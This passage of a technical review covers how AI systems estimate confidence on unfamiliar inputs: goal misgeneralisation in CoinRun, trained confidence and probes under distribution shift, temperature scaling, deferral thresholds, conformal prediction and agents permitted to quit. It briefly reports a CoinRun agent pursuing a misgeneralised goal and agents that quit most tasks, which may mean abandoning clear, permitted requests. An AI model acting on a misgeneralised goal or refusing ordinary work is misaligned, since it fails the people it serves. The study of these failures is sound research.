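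These results support the idea that an agent can detect an ambiguity in its goal and ask a useful question about it. They fall some way short of the paper's subtitle, which speaks of "solving goal misgeneralisation". The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The experiment covered one game with one ambiguity, and the algorithm was proprietary, so outsiders could not easily check it. The agent also had to explore and practise in the new environment, which is harmless in a video game but might not be in a hospital. While practising, it pursued a learned estimate of the reward, which carries its own risks.

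The idea behind ACE does not depend on one company's code. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) had already described a method for image and text classifiers that learns several functions that all fit the labelled data but give different predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. The method then uses a little extra information, such as a few labels, to choose between them. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later described ACE, which applies this approach to cases where the misleading feature and the right answer always coincide in training.

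Candidate goals can disagree with each other and still not be the ones people have in mind. In CoinRun, "coin or wall" and "coin and wall together" also fit every training level. They disagree about a coin in the middle of a level and about a wall with no coin, so a method that looks only for disagreement could settle on that pair, and the person choosing would not be offered the right goal. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that methods of this kind are also highly sensitive to the distribution of the new, unlabelled data. If none of the 50 exploratory levels had shown the coin away from the wall, ACE would have had no data to separate the coin goal from the wall goal.

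## Does a language model's trained confidence hold up on unfamiliar questions?

A language model's confidence output learns from questions whose answers someone has marked right or wrong, but users will ask different questions. More than one rule can fit the training data, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. The output may learn to estimate whether an answer is right, or it may learn something that usually accompanies right answers, such as how strongly the model favours one option.

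### Accuracy or consistency

Yax and colleagues tested which of these rules models learn. They used multiple-choice questions, because a model's probability for each option can be read directly. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency is

1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / (logarithm of the number of options),

which is 0 when the probabilities are spread evenly and 1 when a single option gets all of it. In this example with four options, A is the correct answer.

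| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The researchers gave each of ten open models a small set of extra weights and a linear probe on its last layer, and trained these to predict accuracy before the model answered. The modified copy can no longer answer questions, so it serves as an estimator for the original model. On topics kept out of training, such as ophthalmology and physiology in medicine, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73.

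The average combines two different patterns. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

On a plot of confidence against accuracy, the medical questions form a U. Confidence was about right on questions the model nearly always got right, slightly too low on those where its answers varied, and high again on many where its accuracy was close to zero. This happens because the first and last rows of the table have the same consistency, so an output that follows consistency gives them the same confidence, even though the model is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. The trained confidence also never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was lower than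 that on many questions.

### Distance from the training questions

Arithmetic looks like an exception because its test questions were close to the training questions. The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number. Training had included multiplication by two- and three-digit numbers, as well as one-digit addition and subtraction.

To check this explanation, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic questions, but followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. When models were trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency more closely on every set. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the distance from the training questions grew. The correlation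 between distance and this shift was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

The two rules also appeared at different times. Early in training, the models' confidence came to follow consistency. With more training on science and medicine, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this did not carry over to the test topics. The models seem to have learned how well they did on particular questions.

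The probe sat at the end of the network, just before the option probabilities are computed, so it could simply have copied how concentrated they were. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on the medical questions, but its advantage in following accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared. Information about consistency is therefore present well before the output, while estimating accuracy on familiar topics seems to need the later layers.

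These were small models answering without written reasoning, so the balance may differ in larger models that reason first. Output consistency is still a useful baseline, because developers who have the option probabilities for a multiple-choice question can compute it without training anything. A trained confidence output is worth adding for unfamiliar topics only if it does better than output consistency on those topics.

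### RLCR outside its training questions

Damani and colleagues tested a model's written confidence on unfamiliar questions. They trained the model on questions from HotpotQA using RLCR, which rewards right answers and penalises the squared error of the stated confidence, then tested it on six other sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. The table compares it with a model trained with ordinary 1-or-0 rewards, whose confidence they measured in several ways.

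| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier score, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate grader, squared error | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Separate grader, cross-entropy | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
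| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR did best on the other sets, but its calibration error there was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The probe did reasonably well on HotpotQA but only a little better than ordinary training on the other sets. A developer who tested only on HotpotQA would have thought the probe and the two graders were about equally good.

With an ECE of 0.21, when the model reports 80% confidence on an unfamiliar kind of question, its true accuracy could easily be about 60%, or close to 100%. Subtracting 21 points doesn't help, because the model is sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident, as the results for each set show. The last column gives the Brier score for ignoring the model's confidence and always reporting its average accuracy on that set.

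| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The model was right on 91% of CommonsenseQA questions, so overconfidence could account for at most 9 points of the 30-point calibration error, and most of the error must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, where it was right about 12% of the time, most of the error must be overconfidence. If the model was only underconfident on CommonsenseQA and only overconfident on SimpleQA, its average confidence was about 61% on the first and 46% on the second, a difference of only about 15 points compared with 79 points for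 accuracy. The model had been right on 44% to 62% of HotpotQA questions, depending on how many of the relevant paragraphs it received, and its confidence on the other two sets seems to have stayed near that range.

RLCR clearly outperformed a constant confidence, set to the model's average accuracy, only on TriviaQA. By this measure, knowing that average in a new setting would therefore often be more useful than having the model's confidence in each answer. But RLCR's confidences could still help a user choose which answers to check, which a constant can't do. In this experiment, their ranking of answers transferred to the other datasets even though their values did not, with an average AUROC of 0.68 there and 0.69 on HotpotQA.

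Averages can also make a bad method look good. The ordinary model had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it gave every answer 85% to 100% confidence and happened to be right 91% of the time. The grader trained with squared error had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.63 on GSM8K.

The result also depends on the training questions and the model. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths instead, RLCR's ECE on other subjects was 0.25 and its AUROC was 0.60, down from 0.67 on maths. With Qwen3-8B trained on HotpotQA, the ECE was lower on the other sets (0.17) than on HotpotQA (0.23).

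### Confidence values that a model rarely writes

A model's confidence stays in a narrow range partly because reinforcement learning can only reward the confidence values that the model produces during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) reports that, before any confidence training, three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths problems. The models gave the same few high values to wrong answers as to right ones.

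They prove that the push towards any confidence value is

(probability of writing it) × (its average reward − the average reward of everything the model writes).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.99 and "30%" with probability 0.01. The average squared error is 0.63 for "95%" and 0.21 for "30%". Because the model rarely writes "30%", training pushes it towards that value with a strength of only 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model wrote both equally often, the push would be 0.11, about 25 times as strong.

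Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model had moved between a few confidence values it used often, without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. After training, its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised learning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The training data includes equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model trains on low confidences as well as high ones.

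| Training on maths | ECE, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues tested five reinforcement-learning methods with and without CalibSFT as a first step. On subjects other than maths, the methods had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.24 and 0.48 without CalibSFT, and between 0.17 and 0.19 with it. CalibSFT removed most of the differences between the methods' rewards, but the remaining error was still about twice as large as RLCR's on maths.

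Discrimination also fell here, from 0.82 to 0.69 for RLCR alone, whereas it had barely changed in Damani and colleagues' main experiment. The same reward on the same model, Qwen3-8B, gave an ECE of 0.31 on unfamiliar questions in the study that trained on maths and tested mostly on factual questions and reading, and 0.17 in the study that trained on factual questions. A single "out-of-domain" figure is therefore of little use for judging a method unless the training and test questions are also reported.

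### A larger model

The models discussed so far have at most about 14 billion parameters. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems using their method, CALIBER. It asks the model for its confidence before and after reasoning. They trained the first estimate to match the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second to match whether the answer from that attempt was right. The table gives the results for the second estimate.

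| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 82% | 0.022 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58% | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The GPQA result is the best evidence that trained confidence can hold up on an unfamiliar subject. Accuracy dropped by 24 points, and confidence dropped with it. On those questions, the same model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40 after training with an ordinary 1-or-0 reward and 0.13 after RLCR. How confidence was trained made a large difference. When the researchers swapped the targets of the two estimates, the ECE rose to 0.14 on GPQA and 0.26 on TriviaQA.

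On SimpleQA, however, the model answered one question in twenty correctly, and its average confidence must have been around 45%. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and the model can be wrong without any visible flaw in the question or its reasoning. A hard science problem can provide more signs of error, because the model may get stuck or reach two different results. Size alone does not explain the improvement either, since the 7-billion-parameter version was better calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.30.

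### Probes on new questions

Probes, which read confidence from a model's internal activity, have been tested most thoroughly on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from their training data. Each probe was scored on how good the remaining answers were as the least confident were discarded, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The results below are for the design that transferred best, a small network reading the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

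| Data used to train the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The probability the model gave its own answer scored 0.57 on short answers. This measure needs no training, so unsuitable training data can't make it less reliable. On short answers from unfamiliar datasets, only one trained method beat it, in one setting, and that method was a hybrid that also used the answer's probability. On long answers the probability was useless (−0.01), so a developer can't fall back on it there.

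These results agree with those of Yax and colleagues. How strongly a model favours its own answer still helps predict whether the answer is correct on unfamiliar questions, but a learned link between the model's internal activity and correctness does not transfer. Stacey and colleagues found that a new probe trained on the unfamiliar data worked well again, so the internal activity still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed.

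In most other tests from 2026, confidence estimates got only slightly worse after a small change of subject but much worse after a large one. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carried over reasonably well between datasets in one field, but not consistently from factual questions to maths. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), predictors trained on 25 to 500 examples transferred within a field but did substantially worse across fields.

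Some results are more encouraging. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained a probe in one language and found that it also worked in languages it wasn't trained on, though less well in more distant ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes across three datasets without retraining them. In a Llama model, the probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In a Gemma model, it did worse than always guessing that outcome, so a good result with one model is weak evidence about another.

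The choice of training data can help confidence hold up on unfamiliar questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balanced its training examples so that probes could not rely on superficial features of the answers to predict correctness. Balancing did not improve results on familiar questions for two of the three models, but the balanced probes did better in five of six tests on unfamiliar ones.

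A critic's output can still be a good measure of confidence on unfamiliar questions, despite the failure in CoinRun. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) trained language models to estimate the nutritional content of meals and the prices of products, and used the critic's output as confidence. This confidence tracked the size of the errors better overall than the rival measures did when the meal descriptions were in new languages or the products came from a new category. The standard for a good estimate was the same in those tests as in training, whereas in CoinRun the shift separated the reward from the feature to which the critic had learned to assign high value.

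### Errors that a model repeats every time

If trained confidence falls back on consistency, it will miss errors that a model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues suggest that this may be impossible to fix from within the model, because the model has access only to what it retained from training, not to the truth. Its training text contains falsehoods, so it can encode a false claim as strongly as a true one, and both may produce the same internal signal. No output computed from that signal could then distinguish them.

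The conclusion follows if the signals are the same, which can be tested. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked four models science and trivia questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They measured how well different methods separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and right answers from errors where the answers varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two datasets.

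| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at detecting errors that the model repeated in every sample. These errors can even appear more reliable than correct answers, which sometimes vary between samples.

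The probe's AUROC was at least 0.69, even though it was trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse. It would have been 0.5 if firm errors and right answers looked identical inside the model. An earlier paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), also found questions on which a probe picked out the right answer from 30 samples. So the strong form of the argument is wrong for these questions. A model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one and still represent the two differently, perhaps because one appeared in many sources and the other in a few.

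However, the researchers trained the probe specifically on repeated errors, and a developer who trained one on errors of every kind might get a smaller benefit. The probe may also be detecting that a question belongs to a type the model often gets wrong, rather than that this particular answer is false. That would still be useful, but Yax and colleagues found that this sort of knowledge fades as questions become less familiar. For the question about the Pope, a probe can detect at most that popes are eventually replaced.

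Yax and colleagues add an argument based on memory capacity. If a system stores its knowledge in part of its memory, a complete account of its limits would have to fit in the rest and also describe that rest. This rules out perfect self-knowledge, but not useful estimates of those limits.

This problem may grow with model size. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of repeated errors on science questions was about the same or slightly higher. If newer models follow this trend, checking for consistent answers will miss a growing share of their remaining errors. The tested models date from 2024, so the test needs repeating on newer ones.

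### Evidence from outside the model

Consistency is still useful despite its limits. It reached AUROCs of 0.82 or more on errors that vary, and it needs no training data, so it doesn't have to be adjusted for a new subject.

A second model can help detect firm errors, the wrong answers a model repeats every time, because different models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activity, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. In one test on familiar questions, adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 at best, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88.

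A second model with the same cutoff date will share the first one's outdated facts. Checking against a current document or asking a person who knows the answer can reveal them. A few dozen answers marked by such a person can also be used to correct the confidence output.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized in 2017 with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It divides the model's scores by a temperature *T*. For a single confidence *c*, this raises the odds *c*/(1 − *c*) to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) falls to 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

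Suppose a model moves to a new subject, and someone marks 200 of its answers there.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 80% | 100 | 67 | 67% |

The developer tries different temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the marked answers, which here is about 2. The ECE falls from 0.14 to almost zero. The AUROC is 0.55 before and after, because every answer that had the higher confidence still has it. The 25 wrong answers in the top row remain in the top row. (With more than two labels, temperature scaling can slightly reorder different inputs, but it never changes the label a classifier chooses.)

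Any correction that only stretches or squeezes the scale has this limit. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, for example, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared a probe with the confidence that a small model wrote next to its answer, mostly on reading-comprehension questions. The written confidence had the better ECE, 0.07 against 0.22. But it took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers and was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the probe had an AUROC of about 0.88.

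Rescaling can remove only part of a Brier score. Based on the figures Alves and Vermeersch report, perfect rescaling would lower the probe's score from 0.16 to about 0.09 but leave the written confidence at about 0.15. A developer choosing between two outputs for a new setting should therefore compare their discrimination first, because calibration is easier to fix.

Temperature scaling also can't turn a confidence of 60% into 10%, because it only moves confidences towards or away from 50%. This limit matters for a case like SimpleQA. Platt scaling, a common extension, also adds a constant to the score before converting it back to a probability, so it can lower all the confidences together.

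The correction has to be fitted to answers from the new setting. RLCR's confidence was too high on SimpleQA and too low on CommonsenseQA, so a correction fitted to one would make the other worse. Correcting the average confidence takes few marked answers. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its accuracy on a random sample of 50 marked answers will usually be within 14 points of that, and on a sample of 200, within 7. Even the smaller sample would reveal a 34-point gap between average confidence and accuracy. Changing which answers get higher confidence than others takes more marked answers, because the developer has to train a new probe or grader on them.

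Someone must first notice that the setting has changed. Damani and colleagues describe a check that could help and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence of each distinct answer. Only one can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. If a model gives three different answers 60%, 50% and 40%, the total is 150%, and at least one figure is too high. RLCR's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA and went above it on unfamiliar datasets. The check misses any question on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

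## What should the system do when its confidence is low?

A system with low confidence can ask a person, decline to answer, offer several possible answers, or stop what it is doing. Each option has drawbacks, so the right choice depends on how they compare with the harm a mistake would cause.

### When asking is worth it

Let an error cost *L* and help cost *c*, and suppose for now that the helper is always right. A system whose chance of being right is *q* pays (1 − *q*)*L* on average if it goes ahead, and *c* if it asks. Asking is cheaper when

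*q* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

If an error counts as a loss of 100 and asking for help as a loss of 5, the system should ask when its confidence is below 95%. Going ahead loses 10 on average at 90% confidence and 1 at 99%. Kalai and colleagues propose exams with stated penalties, which follow the same rule.

The rule works only if the reported confidence is close to the true chance of being right. A system that reports 97% but is right 80% of the time goes ahead, which saves the 5 it would pay to ask but has an expected cost of 20. Underconfidence also wastes money. A system that reports 90% but is right 99% of the time pays 5 to ask, to avoid an expected cost of 1. At these prices, underconfidence wastes at most 5 per case, while overconfidence can waste up to 95.

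An error in the reported confidence matters only if it moves the number across the threshold. If the system reports 60% when the true figure is 20%, it still asks, because both are below the threshold.

If the helper is also wrong at some rate *h*, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *hL*, and the threshold drops to 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*. For example, a helper who is wrong 2% of the time lowers the threshold from 95% to 93%.

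An agent that does many kinds of task needs different confidence thresholds for them. If asking for help costs 5, the threshold is 17% for a calendar entry that would cost 6 to fix if wrong, and 99.95% for a bank transfer that could lose 10,000. A developer would need many thousands of marked answers to check that a confidence output is accurate at 99.95%, because only one in 2,000 should be wrong. For actions like that transfer, it is more sensible to always ask than to set a threshold.

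### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Raising the threshold makes the system answer a smaller share of cases. It also lowers the error rate among those it answers, if its confidence helps at all to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a calibrated system faces 1,000 cases, with 99% confidence on 400 of them, 96% on 300, 85% on 200 and 60% on 100. If it answered everything, it would make 4, 12, 30 and 40 errors in the four groups. The last column counts each error as 100 and each request for help as 5, as before.

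| Answers when confidence is at least | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always) | 100% | 8.6% | 8,600 |
| 85% | 90% | 5.1% | 5,100 |
| 96% | 70% | 2.3% | 3,100 |
| 99% | 40% | 1.0% | 3,400 |
| Never answers | 0% | – | 5,000 |

Moving from 96% to 99% gives the lowest error rate but raises the total cost, because the 300 extra requests for help cost more than the 12 errors prevented. If the confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the error rate would stay at 8.6% however few cases the system answered.

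In a new setting, the system might be right on only 80% of the 300 cases it rates at 96%. If it keeps the threshold that used to be best, the error rate among its answers rises from 2.3% to 9.1% and the total cost rises to 7,900, compared with 5,000 for handing every case to a person.

### A set of answers that usually contains the right one

Conformal prediction is a way to express doubt without declining. It turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. The simplest version has four steps:

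1. Set aside some cases with known answers that played no part in training, say 99 of them. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score how badly the model did on each. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case is like the calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model gets a high cut-off and produces long sets.

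With a cut-off of 0.8, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. If a model gives psoriasis 70%, eczema 25% and ringworm 5%, the set is psoriasis and eczema. If it gives psoriasis 95%, the set is psoriasis alone.

The 90% is an average over all cases. A method could include the right answer every time for the 80% of patients with common diseases and only half the time for the other 20%, and still meet its target. *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI* (Kim, O'Hagan and Ročková, 2024) addresses this with a method called conformal tree, which sorts the calibration questions into groups within which the model performs similarly and gives each group its own cut-off. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on systems whose internals and training data are secret.

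Chicago Booth Review's *Is ChatGPT Confident About Its Answer or Just Bluffing?* (2025) describes two tests of the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one, the model diagnosed skin conditions from descriptions of symptoms. For psoriasis, a common disease, the sets held 1.77 diagnoses on average. For pityriasis rubra pilaris, which is rare and has fewer distinguishing features, they held every disease on the list. "We were able to force ChatGPT into saying 'I do not know,'" Ročková said. In 96% of cases the sets were no larger than those from traditional conformal methods. In the other test, the model predicted which US state a legislator represented from a measure of the legislator's ideology. For one legislator from Indiana, the traditional set held 34 states and the new method's set held 19.

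A full list always contains the right diagnosis and is no use for choosing a treatment, but it does show a doctor that the model can't help with this patient. A developer who wants the system to act whenever its set has a single answer has to measure the error rate of those answers separately, because the 90% figure is an average over all sets and single answers may be right less often. Suppose half the sets are full lists, which are never wrong, and the other half are single answers that are right 80% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, but the system is wrong in one in five of the cases where it acts.

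Chatbots pose a further problem because they write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. *Conf-Gen* adapts a method related to conformal prediction for language models and image generators.

### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new case with any calibration case would make no statistical difference. A changed environment breaks this assumption. If the model does worse on new cases than on the calibration cases, the new cases' scores no longer spread evenly over the ranking, and more than 10% of right answers fall above the cut-off.

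Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) changed on eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. The models trained on records from before February 2020. Lee set the cut-offs for 90% coverage with data from February to July 2020, then tested on later records, from the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another, and three of the eight tasks lost more than 70 points. On the tasks that failed worst, the models' predictions became more concentrated as they became wrong.

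Standard tests for distribution shift didn't help to tell these cases apart, because they detected a shift on all eight tasks, including the one that lost 0.1 points. A model's reliance on its single most important input was more informative. The three worst models all drew between 47% and 54% of their predictive weight from one input, and across the eight tasks this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. The share can be measured before deployment, but Lee found it a reliable warning sign mainly for models built from sequences of decision trees. For a neural network, the correlation was 0.43. The warning sign also gave a false alarm on the task that lost 0.1 points, where the top input had 43% of the weight.

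Several repairs exist, and each needs something that a developer may not have.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the developer can reweight the calibration cases, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) proposes. Each case is weighted by how much more common its kind of input is in the new setting. If 10% of the calibration patients were over 70 and 40% of the new clinic's patients are, each older patient counts four times and each younger one two-thirds. The developer has to know these ratios or estimate them from a large set of new inputs, which don't need labels. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) spells out another condition, that the right answer for a given input has stayed the same. Reweighting therefore can't fix an outdated answer about who is Pope. It also can't help with snow if no calibration case contained any, because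 there are no snow cases to give extra weight to.

A developer who suspects gradual drift can give more weight to calibration cases close to the present one, for example the most recent. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit on the coverage lost to drift. The loss is at most a weighted average of how much the data's distribution would change if the new case swapped places with each old one. If no swap changed the probability of any event by more than 0.02, a 90% target would yield at least 88% coverage. In practice nobody knows how large these changes are, so the theorem is more useful as a reason for the weighting than as a way to calculate coverage.

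When correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, the system can adjust as it goes. Adaptive conformal inference widens its prediction sets after a miss, when a set leaves out the correct answer, and narrows them slightly after a hit. If a miss moves the target nine times as far as a hit does, the movements balance when one set in ten misses. Lee found that this method restored average coverage even under severe shift, but made the sets substantially less informative. Retraining recovered about 19 points of coverage, though that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

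### Giving an agent permission to quit

Many agents have no calibrated confidence output. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether a plain instruction to quit when in doubt could partly substitute for one. They gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks from the ToolEmu benchmark, with tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The requests are harmless, but each leaves out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, and the note contains two addresses.

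Each model did every task under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention quitting. The "simple quit" version added that the agent could stop at any time. The "specified quit" version told the agent to stop if it could not rule out harm from any available action, or if it lacked the information to act safely, but to continue if it had a safe action available. A researcher who knew nothing about the benchmark wrote those rules. In the Bitcoin example, the baseline agent sent the money to the first address. The simple quit agent noted the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. The specified quit agent stopped and asked which address the user meant.

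Another language model scored every attempt for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. The table shows average changes from the baseline.

| Instructions and models | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple quit, all 12 | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Specified quit, all 12 | +0.40 | −0.03 |
| Specified quit, six proprietary | +0.64 | −0.10 |
| Specified quit, six open-weight | +0.15 | +0.04 |

The results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness. GPT-4o's safety rose by 0.97, but its helpfulness fell by 0.31. GPT-5 was the safest model to begin with and quit only 12% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

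Part of the gain in safety comes from the scoring, which depends on the risk of the actions an agent carried out, so an agent that quits before doing anything gets full marks. The loss of helpfulness may be small because ToolEmu's tasks are ambiguous by design, and stopping to ask is often the most useful response to them. The experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon an ordinary, clear request.

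The experiment also lacks a control, as Plaut, who supervised the work, acknowledges. The specified instructions differ from the baseline both by allowing the agent to quit and by telling it to think about safety, so a prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting might have produced some or all of the gain. The team plans to add that comparison. Until then, the result is better evidence for adding such instructions to an agent's prompt, which takes almost no effort, than for the claim that the option to quit caused the gain.

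### Heaven or Hell

Using an average harm per error makes sense if later successes can make up for the errors, but some errors are too large for that. Plaut gives an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 on every later step, with no way back. Nothing the agent has observed shows which is which, so it can only guess, whatever learning method it uses.

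Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or that someone resets it. Trying everything is a fine strategy under that assumption, but not for a surgical robot. A guarantee for such cases needs a different assumption, and the two obvious candidates are that the agent has a mentor to ask or that it has a safe way to do nothing.

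### Asking a mentor less and less

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors are permanent. At each step, the agent picks a default action and searches its record for a situation within a small distance ε of the current one in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it takes that action without asking. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor would do, and adds the situation to its record. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its defaults.

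The proof assumes "local generalization". Under this assumption, if the agent takes an action that the mentor chose in another situation, the chance of disaster rises by at most *K* times the distance between the two situations, compared with what the mentor would do. The agent treats a situation as familiar if it is within a distance ε of one where the mentor chose the action. If *K* is 1 and ε is 0.001, acting alone in a familiar situation adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of disaster. The agent uses a smaller ε when the total number of steps, *T*, is larger.

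Both the number of requests and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow no faster than roughly

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

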